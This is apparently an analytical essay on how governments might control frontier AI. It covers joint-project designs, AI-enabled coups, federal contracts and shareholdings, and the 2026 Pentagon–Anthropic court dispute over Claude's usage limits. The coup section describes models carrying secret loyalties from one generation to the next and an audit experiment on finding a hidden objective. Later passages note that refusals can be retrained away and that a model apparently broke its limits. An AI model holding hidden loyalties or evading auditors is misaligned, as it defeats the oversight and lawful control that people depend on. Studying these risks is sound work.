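| How securely to keep it | Left open | US security agencies | Company, to standards the host government can set | Government project |
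| Who may have it | Left open | US government first, then users and licensed firms in member states | Company, unless the host government blocks a sale | Board approves use inside the project |
| What it may be used for | Left open | Mainly US government | Company, within each country's laws | Policy officials, with the board judging technical safety |
| Whether to delay or stop | Left open, with speed as the aim | US government, though members can stop paying | Company or host government | Staff briefly, then the board, or the president |

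### One project or several

Competing companies have a reason to cut corners on safety. Hastings-Woodhouse noted that Anthropic's safety policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if a less careful rival was overtaking it. A single project could set one threshold for pausing and keep to it without falling behind an American competitor. By combining the West's computing power, it might also get far enough ahead of China to slow down at the most dangerous point.

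Security is the other main argument for a single project. The government would have fewer systems to defend and could apply its own security methods. Belfield described what the two highest RAND security levels might require: windowless rooms, no personal devices, questions about finances and drug use, and approval before foreign travel. American law also generally forbids companies from rejecting non-citizens unless the government requires them to. He therefore doubted that any company would adopt such measures unless its competitors had to as well.

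Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives the most thorough case against merging Western projects. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, called the paper a rough note and its conclusion very uncertain, but its best guess was that a single project would be "probably net bad". Forethought warned that China might respond by merging its own efforts, trying harder to steal model weights, or even blockading Taiwan. It also argued that a merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and less inventive, and that a government that had justified the project by the need to beat China would find it politically harder to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

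Forethought also questioned whether a single project would be more secure, since it might have more staff and buildings than the separate companies combined and would be a more tempting target. Washington could instead help or require several companies to reach the same standard. This seems right in principle, judging by defence contractors, but each extra site needs vetted staff and skilled defenders. If those are scarce, protecting five companies could be much harder than protecting one. Nobody had tested this at the highest security level.

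Competition can also encourage safety. Companies examine one another's models, publish safety research to appear responsible and sell to customers who want reliable products. Regulation could limit the worst corner-cutting among a few companies. But a company that pauses voluntarily can still lose ground, as Anthropic risked doing when it postponed training its next flagship model in late 2026. Its rivals can use the time to catch up unless a law binds them too.

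Forethought disputed the claim, made by some supporters of a single project, that it will happen anyway and people should work on making it a good one. It argued that although rising costs point towards fewer projects, if training costs $10 billion and a model could earn $25 billion, two companies could each train one, split the revenue and still make money. Self-improving AI might let one developer get far ahead, but a government could make the leader sell cheap access to nearly its best models, or sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. National-security concerns imply only that government will want influence, which it can get through contracts.

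An international project would avoid giving one country all the control, but would be much harder to negotiate. Bostrom thought a worldwide public project would take years to negotiate and would have great difficulty keeping secrets with staff from nearly 200 countries. Forethought's note *An international project to develop AGI* includes a plain-English draft treaty. Most of the work in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) came from a line of research its authors did not plan to continue.

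### The danger of concentrated power

The most serious objection to a single project is that its leaders could use it against their own country. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, begin from the fact that even dictators need people. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to carry out policies, so both can refuse. AI that does their jobs could remove this obstacle in three ways:

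- A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- A company's chief executive has AI systems build the next generation of models to serve him secretly. Each generation passes the loyalty on, until armed forces use models that carry it.
- A few people keep the best models to themselves and use them for hacking, designing weapons and political strategy.

Such AI workers could outnumber any army, but the estimates vary too widely to support a more precise claim. Davidson and colleagues used an estimate that the largest AI company would have computing power of about 10^23 operations a second by 2030. Estimates for a human brain run from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. If AI became as efficient as a brain, the company's computing power would be enough for between one million and ten billion workers.

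All three routes depend on AI that surpasses top experts in the relevant fields, and two also require important institutions to rely on it. The same danger exists with several companies, whose chief executives are even less accountable to voters. But a single project would make it worse, because no independent laboratory of similar skill could examine its models and no competitor would push it to sell its best ones. If the whole government used its models, a hidden loyalty in them would affect every system at once.

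In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought also suggests that the first project to build AGI could in effect become a world government if progress then accelerated enough. This is much more speculative than a domestic coup, because the project would also have to outpace every other country.

### Checks on the people in charge

Congress has the most power before a project starts. If the clusters cost as much as Belfield expected, the president would probably need Congress to pay for them, and lawmakers could demand an independent board, regular reports and a ban on partisan use in exchange. Once work begins, secrecy can make oversight nominal. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman did not know about it until he became president. Davidson and colleagues therefore want legislators from every major party to receive information about the most capable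 models, and Congress to hire people who can understand it.

Splitting control among several key-holders makes it harder for one person to misuse the system. Belfield describes chips that would begin a training run only after every party had approved it cryptographically. For military AI, Davidson and colleagues suggest that orders pass through several senior officials, possibly with a judge able to veto them. This works only if the key-holders are independent, because a president who can dismiss all of them can replace those who refuse. International promises can fail too. Davidson and colleagues cite as a model the 1943 Quebec Agreement, which set up a joint American, British and Canadian committee on nuclear weapons, but Belfield notes that the United States denied Britain and Canada access to the bomb after the war.

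Auditors face technical as well as political obstacles to finding hidden loyalties in AI models. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which teams tried to find an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. The teams with access to the training data found it, while a team that could only question the model did not. To be useful, auditors therefore need the training data, which a secretive project would be most reluctant to share. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed a special inspector general for the project and a separate team to estimate its risks, but she admitted that few people have skills in both auditing and AI. In a single project, the auditors might also depend on the project's own AI systems, which could have the same hidden loyalty as the model they are auditing.

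Training AI to refuse illegal orders would replace some of the resistance that soldiers and officials provide now. Davidson and colleagues want developers to write rules requiring refusal into model specifications, the documents that describe how a model should behave, and into their contracts with governments. Unlike human officers, copies of a model can all follow the same rule, so a well-trained model could be a very reliable obstacle to illegal orders.

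The same uniformity means one mistake affects every copy. Laws are often ambiguous, and a would-be autocrat can do much that is legal, such as lobbying and spreading propaganda. People with access to the weights can retrain a model to drop its refusals, or use a version that never had them. The Hugging Face break-in is further evidence that developers could not yet rely on models to stay within limits. A government may also object to the refusals. If the model decides what is lawful, its developer gains influence over state policy, but if government lawyers decide, the check is weak when the government itself is trying to abuse its power.

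Davidson and colleagues concede that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argue that even removable barriers would prevent some attempts, because most people who seize power take an opportunity when they see one. This is plausible, but safeguards that other powerful people can defend are still preferable. Buying military AI from several independent companies is one of the better safeguards, because each company has skilled staff, a reputation to protect and a commercial reason to expose hidden loyalties in a rival's systems. Merging the companies would remove this check.

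### Parts of the designs in use by December 2026

The United States had no joint project, and so no expert board with binding power over frontier training. The existing arrangement was closest to Bostrom's design, without its promises to investors. Companies chose what to train, but the government had shown in June that it could cut off their customers. Trump's remark that he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic did not give investors the assurance of independence that Bostrom thought they would need.

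CAISI's agreements and the pre-release access offered under the June order were voluntary versions of the testing that Belfield and Hastings-Woodhouse wanted. Early access can help officials find dangers, but Davidson and colleagues would also consider it a risk if only a few people in the executive branch had it.

There was no sign of the shared decisions with allies that Belfield had proposed. British and American scientists had tested models together, but Lutnick's June order shut out citizens of allied countries as well as rival ones.

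## Contracts, infrastructure and government shareholdings, 2025 to 2026

The second Trump administration dealt with several AI companies at once rather than starting a joint project. It offered them contracts, quicker permits and help with sales abroad. In return it got cheap software, donated computing time, and shares in chipmakers and other suppliers.

### The 2025 contracts

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to bring their models into military work. Each was worth up to $200 million, according to CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. xAI said the same day that its products were available to buy, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). By signing with four suppliers on equal terms, the Pentagon avoided relying on any one of them, which helped during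 its 2026 dispute with Anthropic over the uses that Claude's terms allowed.

Civilian agencies paid almost nothing. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to supply federal agencies with their chatbots for $1, and Google asked 47 cents an agency. These prices cannot cover the cost of running the models, so the companies presumably hoped that federal workers would get used to the tools and that agencies would later pay full price. An agency that pays $1 has little leverage from withholding payment, but it can still drop the product, and the company would then lose those future sales.

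One of three orders that Trump signed in July 2025 requires developers to make sure that the language models they sell to the government are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Mondaq's *America's AI Action Plan* concludes that developers will have to adjust their guardrails to comply. A developer can probably meet the requirement with a separate federal version, so the order has little effect on what the developer builds for everyone else.

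### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. The government has large scientific datasets on energy, health and manufacturing, and frontier AI companies have the best models. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes a plan to combine them. In December the Department of Energy signed agreements with 24 organisations, according to insideHPC's *Genesis Mission* (2025).

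By July 2026 more than 15 agencies had joined the Genesis Mission, with over $5 billion in federal commitments, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). That month the Department of Energy (2026) reported more than $800 million in commitments from partners, including computing credits, access to AI models and some direct funding.

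Eleven technology companies pledged another $2.4 billion on 8 October. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD, $200 million from OpenAI, and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google. Six smaller pledges made up the rest.

The Vanguard USA's *Genesis Mission gets $2.4B in compute credits from 11 firms* reports that the companies promised computing credits and software, not cash, and that the White House did not explain how it had calculated their value or when the companies would deliver them. A company that values its credits at list price gives up less than the announced sum. Amazon's cloud division, for example, will provide up to $50 million in credits over three years. Researchers apply these credits to existing contracts, so they are in effect a discount on services that agencies already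 buy.

The pledges show how little the Pentagon contracts mattered as income. OpenAI promised the Genesis Mission credits worth as much as the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. Anthropic made its pledge 13 days after an appeals court upheld one of its designations as a supply-chain risk, so it evidently still saw value in helping one part of the government while fighting another in court.

### What $200 million is worth to Anthropic

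If the Pentagon had threatened only to cancel Anthropic's contract, the company would have stood to lose at most $200 million, the contract's ceiling. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, according to its securities filing of 2 November 2026, so the ceiling equals about 1.2% of the quarter's revenue, or about 26 hours' worth.

The threat would have been more serious a year earlier, because the contract was the same size and Anthropic was a twelfth as large. In the third quarter of 2025, just after the award, Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion, so the contract's ceiling equalled 14% of the quarter's revenue, or 13 days' worth.

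This comparison still overstates the contract's relative size, because the Pentagon could spread the money over more than one quarter and need not spend all of it. But the comparison leaves out the contractors that a supply-chain risk designation can scare off, and their combined spending could be far larger than the Pentagon's.

### Favours worth more than cash

Frontier AI companies need computing power, and new data centres need land, electricity and permits. In July 2025 the Trump administration published a plan with about 90 recommendations. According to Reuters' *Trump Administration to Supercharge AI Sales to Allies, Loosen Environmental Rules* (2025), the plan would open federal land to data centres and their power supplies, exempt some of them from environmental review and simplify permits under the Clean Water Act. Trump also wanted a single federal standard for AI in place of 50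 state ones.

In 2025 OpenAI reportedly agreed to pay the cloud company Oracle $300 billion over five years for about 4.5 gigawatts of computing capacity, or about $13 billion per gigawatt per year. At that price, opening a one-gigawatt data centre a month early would provide roughly $1.1 billion worth of computing, more than five times the ceiling of a Pentagon contract.

Washington can only partly speed up data centre construction, because states and towns also control building and electricity. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that when *TIME* interviewed Trump in September 2026, it cited a poll in which 71% of Americans opposed building data centres. Such opposition makes federal land more valuable to the companies. But a permit gives officials little leverage once the data centre is running, because they cannot easily revoke it.

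Export help gives officials longer-lasting leverage because a company may need new licences for new customers. Under a programme that grew from the July 2025 orders, groups of companies offer foreign buyers complete packages of American AI technology, covering chips, data tools, models, security and applications. The Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* promises the chosen groups help from American diplomats and trade officials, faster handling of export licence applications and priority access to federal financing.

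Shortly before Commerce announced its choices, The Wall Street Journal reported that they would include Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic and called them "national champions", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*. The programme was broader than that nickname suggests. Commerce received 78 applications and picked 33 groups under 19 lead companies, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. The software company Salesforce was among those chosen (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). The selected groups received support in winning export contracts, but no contracts.

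With so many winners, the label probably does little to favour one frontier AI company over another. Its main value is quicker licences from the Commerce Department, which also cut off Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026. A company that builds a large foreign business on fast approvals has more to lose if the department slows them down.

The Commerce Department has also charged chipmakers for permission to export. In April 2025 it banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China on security grounds. By August it had agreed to license the chip if Nvidia and AMD gave the government 15% of their revenue from China, and in December it cleared the much stronger H200 in return for 25%. Beijing eventually blocked that sale, according to Persuasion's *A New State Capitalism*, which also argues that the fee may be unconstitutional. The objection is serious because the US Constitution forbids taxes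 on exports. The arrangement also undermined the security reason for the ban, because the payments do not make the chips less useful to the Chinese military.

The administration's most valuable favour to AI companies may be its opposition to regulation, which covers every model they release. But this gives officials little leverage over any one company, because they cannot easily withdraw a general policy from a single firm.

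### Help in exchange for visibility

Officials could ask for information in return for these favours. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) proposed that companies tell the government about their internal AI systems in exchange for energy and better state protection. Most of the team work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour.

Internal deployment means that a company uses a model itself without selling it. A company may keep its best model in-house because the model can do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, and so help build the next one. The public then sees no product, and rules that apply only to released models may not cover it. Stix and colleagues fear that a model with hidden aims could sabotage its successors, or that a company could build up great power before anyone outside noticed.

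They want companies to document a system's abilities, test results and safety measures before using it internally, and to share the documents with selected staff and relevant agencies.

The proposal has two weaknesses. The trade is voluntary, so a company with enough electricity and good security can decline it. The government also has to withhold the favours until it gets the information, but three months after the paper appeared, the administration began offering land and faster permits without asking for it. Export licences would suit the trade better, because Commerce already reviews each export package against national security requirements and could ask for information about internal models at the same time.

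Like Biden's reporting duty, such disclosure would give officials a warning but no power to stop anything. The warning would matter because by late 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models.

### Intel and the voting terms

The administration's largest shareholding is in Intel. In August 2025 it received 433.3 million new shares, 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 each. About $5.7 billion of this was grants already awarded but not yet paid under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories. The other $3.2 billion came from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for defence. Intel therefore gave up shares mostly for money it had already expected to receive. The deal made the government Intel's largest shareholder, according to Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare.

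The government has no seat on Intel's board and no special right to information, and outside narrow exceptions it must vote with the board. The newsletter essay *Trump Isn't Socializing Industry. He's De-Socializing Corporate Losses*, by Amuse on X, defends the deal and argues from these terms that the government is only a passive investor.

The US government's deal with Intel gives it a 9.9% stake and a warrant, a right to buy more shares later at a set price. For five years, the government can buy another 5% if Intel stops owning a majority of its foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies. This discourages Intel from selling the factories that Washington wants to keep in American hands, so the warrant could affect Intel's decisions more than the stake does.

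The shares also gained a great deal of value on paper. They were worth as much as $61 billion before falling to roughly $41 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Mint republished. Trump told *TIME* that the government had made about $60 billion, a figure close to the stake's peak value that did not subtract what it had cost. Even so, the gain is large enough to explain why he wanted more deals of this kind.

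### More than 40 further deals

The Wall Street Journal counted 43 share or warrant deals since the start of Trump's second term, at a cost of around $30 billion. Fourteen were in semiconductors and at least 16 in metals, minerals and natural resources. Nine quantum-computing companies also agreed to give the government stakes. The Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* uses a stricter count of one entry per company and lists 41. The government had closed 15 of these deals, partly closed four and only announced the other 22, so the headline totals overstate how much it already owned.

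The legal basis for these shareholdings is weak. According to the Cato Institute's *The Government's Unprecedented Equity Portfolio Has a Distressingly Weak Legal Foundation*, none of the laws the administration cites expressly lets it take shares in a private company. Cato opposes state ownership in general, but its evidence for this claim is good. Congress explicitly permitted shareholdings in its 2008 bank rescue and its 2020 pandemic relief law, and rejected such permission in the CHIPS Act. A 2026 Senate defence bill would have authorised Pentagon stakes until 2037, but only in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, not in developers of AI models. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former head of the Congressional Budget Office, opposed the proposal because the Pentagon would face a conflict of interest if it owned part of one supplier and a rival offered a better price.

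Companies can refuse to give the government a stake. In July 2026 the Commerce Department sought 51% of Pure Lithium, a battery start-up, and Lutnick reportedly told its chief executive that the government needed control so that the Pentagon and other agencies could use the batteries. The company offered 9.9%, Commerce insisted on 51%, and the talks failed, according to Cato Institute's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt*, which draws on a Reuters report. Lutnick's reason was weak, because the government can buy and test batteries without owning the manufacturer. The demand for 51% also shows that officials did not always want a passive stake.

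### Shares in the frontier AI companies

The idea of a government stake in the frontier AI companies came from OpenAI's Sam Altman, who suggested it to Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Trump’s Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*. Under his plan, OpenAI and other AI companies would donate shares to start a public fund, a person familiar with the talks said in a report that the Miami Herald carried.

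In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed something much larger, a one-time 50% tax on the top AI companies, payable in shares. Days later Trump said that sharing the companies' wealth with the public "would be a beautiful thing", while people in the industry were discussing stakes of 1% to 5%, according to Axios' *Trump* (2026). Reports emerged in July that OpenAI had suggested 5%. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) added that other AI developers might give the same share and that the plan might need an act of Congress. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic. Trump gave his "I might" answer to *TIME* on 28 September, in an interview in which he also ruled out nationalising the AI companies.

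Altman's plan would help AI companies resist demands for larger stakes, because a company that has already given the public 5% can argue more easily against giving it 50%. Some industry leaders also thought that shared ownership would improve AI's poor public image.

| Company and valuation | 5% stake | 50% stake |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at $852 billion (March 2026) | $42.6 billion | $426 billion |
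| Anthropic at $965 billion (mid-2026) | $48.25 billion | $482.5 billion |
| OpenAI at $1.4 trillion (its reported target in autumn 2026) | $70 billion | $700 billion |

At the first two valuations, 5% of both companies is worth about $91 billion, or roughly $270 per person in the United States. Half of both would be worth about $2,700 per person. People could spend this money only if the fund sold shares or the companies paid dividends. Fortune (2026) called a stake in companies that burn tens of billions of dollars a year "a bailout in a blazer". The criticism is fair if the government pays for its shares. Donated shares would cost it nothing at first, but officials might later want to rescue their investment if the company ran short of money.

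A 5% stake carries very few votes. If the company issues new shares to create the stake, it issues one for every 19 that exist, which gives the government one vote in 20 when all shares have equal votes. Founders often hold shares with extra votes, which reduces the government's portion. For example, if a tenth of all shares carry ten votes each and the rest, including the government's, carry one, the government's 5% of the shares has only 2.6% of the votes. If officials also promised to vote with the board, as they did at Intel, they would have almost no independent say.

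A 5% shareholder could not choose the directors at OpenAI or Anthropic, even with full voting rights. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, and a trust designed to have no financial interest in Anthropic can choose a majority of Anthropic's directors. Altman's plan would therefore give the public some of the profits but leave all five decisions where they are now. Sanders's 50% stake could bring real control if the shares carried normal votes and Congress also changed the rules for choosing directors. A golden share like the one in US Steel could also bring some control, at almost no cost.

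In November 2026, the White House seems to have influenced Nvidia while the government held no shares in it, as with Intel the year before. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after dismissing him, allegedly after intense White House lobbying, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*. Trump said the next day that it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of Nvidia too.

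### Dependence and the missing exit plan

A shareholding makes the government depend on the company as well. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that 2% of a $3 trillion company is worth $60 billion and warns that such a stake would give the government an incentive to help the company grow. The incentive would be strongest when officials had to decide whether to delay a dangerous model. If a delay cut the value of a $1.4 trillion company by a tenth, a 5% stake would lose $7 billion. Officials might still order the delay, but it would reduce the value of a fund that the president boasted about.

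Some Democrats see these stakes as useful. Doug Farrar, a former official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, said that the government's holdings in the AI supply chain could give a future president "an important point of leverage" to regulate the industry, according to the Cato Institute's *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40—Democrats Have Plans for It*. The holdings may give leverage over suppliers, because a regulator could press chipmakers to report on their customers. But Congress can give regulators that power by law, without giving them a reason to care about the companies' share prices.

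Klaassen's main criticism is that the stakes are bids for control with no exit plan, whereas earlier governments bought shares to rescue failing firms. The Treasury sold its last shares in General Motors in December 2013, four and a half years after the company's bankruptcy. A rescue can end once the company can survive without government support, but the Intel deal is meant to keep an important industry in American hands, and that task may never be finished.

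Klaassen's word "control" does not fit Intel's voting terms, but the criticism about exit is sound. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, complained to The Wall Street Journal that the portfolio had many dealmakers and no chief investment officer. The Democrats were also unlikely to sell all the stakes if they won the presidency. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had called for a permanent investment fund, and Bharat Ramamurti, a former economic adviser to Biden, warned against dropping the stakes just because one failed.

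Without an exit plan, officials can also pressure the company by threatening to sell the government's shares. A president who announced that the government was about to sell $70 billion of OpenAI shares could push the price down and hurt every employee paid in stock. Congress could prevent this by setting a fixed sale schedule before the government received any shares.

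## The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over permitted uses, 2026

When the Pentagon signed its contract with Anthropic in July 2025, the company's terms already prohibited two uses of its model. Over the following months the department tried to remove those limits, and the two sides fought over them in emails, in the press and finally in two federal courts, which reached opposite results.

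### The contract and its two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. The July contract was for two years. Neither side disputes these facts, most of which come from Judge Rita Lin's August ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

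Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its commercial ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. They always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision. Both limits were only contractual, because once Claude Gov was running on military systems, Anthropic could not see the prompts, alter the model or switch it off. The Pentagon also tested each new version before using it.

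In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted Claude for GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. From 4 December Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged draft contract language by email. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy, ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract through which the department bought AI services.

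Such a clause lets the customer do whatever the law allows, and government lawyers are in practice the first to decide what is lawful. If the work is classified, a court may never review their decision. Amodei argued that existing surveillance law was written without AI in mind. For example, agencies can buy many kinds of personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a capable model could combine them into detailed profiles of millions of people. He also objected to letting Claude make lethal decisions alone, because he thought it was not reliable enough.

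The capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, by US forces on 3 January added to the tension. According to press reports, Anthropic had raised concerns about Claude's role in the raid with Palantir, whose military software used the model. Michael took this as a sign that Anthropic might one day make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to Claude's use in the raid.

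### The ultimatum and the president's order

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that the department had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. This account comes from Anthropic's head of policy, and the government did not dispute it.

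Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" grant the access the Pentagon wanted. In private negotiations, he had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though agencies such as the Pentagon got six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. Taken literally, that would have forced Amazon, which sells cloud computing to both Anthropic and the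 Pentagon, to choose between them.

Afterwards, Michael wrote a four-page risk memo dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed determinations under two statutes on 3 March. Anthropic received the letters on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei revised contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but neither chooses Anthropic's chief executive. Commanders also need to know in advance what their tools will do. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) wrote for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a vendor reserving control over lawful military uses makes operations uncertain. Michael said that at a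 meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer in a crisis could reasonably see it as having to ask a company for permission.

Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows how its product fails and may refuse to sell it for a purpose it considers unsafe. That refusal does not stop the government from using another product for the same purpose. In May, the company's lawyer told the appeals court that if the model did not meet the government's needs, the government could simply not buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

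The government can decide what its forces do while the company decides what it sells, as long as the Pentagon has other suppliers. These powers conflict when a supplier is hard to replace, or when its model is built into other contractors' products, so that its terms bind officers who never negotiated them. The Pentagon had the second problem to some extent with Palantir. But Hegseth himself said he had plenty of alternatives, so the accountability argument is a good reason to end the contract and a poor one for telling other companies to shun Anthropic.

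### What the threat to compel could have achieved

Hegseth never invoked the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so no court decided whether he could. His most obvious tool was a priority order. Under the regulations, a company may reject such an order if the buyer will not meet the company's regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something the company does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that the two limits were regular terms and that it had never sold Claude without them.

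The government would have had a decent reply, because the limits were clauses in a contract, and an order for the existing Claude Gov without those clauses would have required almost no new work. An order to retrain Claude to do things it refused would have been much harder to defend. Anthropic could have argued that the government was forcing its engineers to create something new and to express views they rejected, which would raise a free-speech question. It could also have cited the 1952 steel seizure case to argue that Congress had never authorised such an order.

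Even a victory in court might not have helped the Pentagon for long. It could have obtained the current model without the limits, but AI models go out of date within months, and a company working under compulsion has little reason to build a good military successor. Wilfully disobeying a priority order is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison for the person responsible, or both, which is a small penalty for a firm of Anthropic's size. The threat was probably more useful for frightening executives than for getting better software.

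Lin thought the threat undermined the designation, because it treated Anthropic as essential to national security a few days before Hegseth called the company a danger. An army can depend on a supplier it distrusts, so the two claims do not strictly contradict each other. But Michael tried to sign a new contract the day after the designation, which an official who feared sabotage would hardly have done.

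### Two statutes for excluding a supplier

Hegseth relied on two laws that Congress wrote mainly with hostile or compromised suppliers in mind. 10 U.S.C. 3252 applies only to the Pentagon's national-security systems, such as those for intelligence or for commanding troops. To use it, the defense secretary must take three steps:

1. Consult procurement officials and, under the department's own rules, obtain a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence.
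2. Determine in writing that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available.
3. Notify the relevant committees of Congress and explain which less intrusive measures he considered.

The other statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and other agencies can use it too. The head of the agency first gets a joint recommendation from its senior acquisition and information officers. The agency then tells the supplier why it is considering exclusion and gives it 30 days to respond. The head of the agency then makes written findings much like those under section 3252 and informs Congress. If national security is urgently at stake, the agency can exclude the supplier first and hear its response later. Hegseth used this exception.

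| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct that counts | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data or other manipulation |
| Notice to the supplier beforehand | The statute does not require it | Required, except in urgent cases |
| Court that reviews it | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
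| Anthropic's result | Lin set it aside on 27 August | D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September |

Neither law lets the defense secretary bar contractors from dealing with a supplier on work unrelated to the government. The government's lawyers conceded in court that no statute authorized Hegseth's post announcing such a ban.

### The rulings in California

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. On 26 March Lin issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the president's order, Hegseth's post and the section 3252 designation. The injunction restored the situation as of 27 February but did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude or prevent it from lawfully changing suppliers. The government appealed without asking for an emergency stay.

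In her final ruling of 27 August, Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. She cited Michael's memo, which dated the rise in risk to the weeks when the company was arguing "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press", and posts in which Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's ideology. She also pointed to the breadth of the penalties. A fear that Claude might fail in combat does not explain why Trump ordered civilian agencies to stop using it.

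Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first, which might have corrected a mistake. The memo warned that the company could disable Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic had no such access, and the government later stopped claiming that it did. The government's lawyers argued instead that a future version might contain hidden flaws, but they conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model whose workings are opaque.

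Lin held that section 3252 is about covert attacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, wrote the risk assessment, although the rules assigned it to the under secretary for intelligence. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures.

In a claim that recalled the steel case, Anthropic argued that Trump had no legal power to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin found that Anthropic had not shown this. She ruled against the order instead because of its motive and the lack of a hearing, and left open how far a president may go in choosing the government's suppliers.

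### The ruling in Washington

The case over the 2018 law went differently. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against having a court manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*.

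On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" to cover any supplier that shapes a product so that it will not do certain things. The law, he wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." He accepted that Anthropic could not alter a model after deployment, but reasoned that the Pentagon would need new versions, that Anthropic trains restrictions into each of them, and that the department could reasonably fear that a future Claude would refuse work the Pentagon considered lawful and necessary.

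Katsas also held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining every contractor's use of Claude. Even if Hegseth should have given advance notice, Katsas reasoned, the error was harmless because Anthropic had since responded and Hegseth had rejected its arguments on 3 June.

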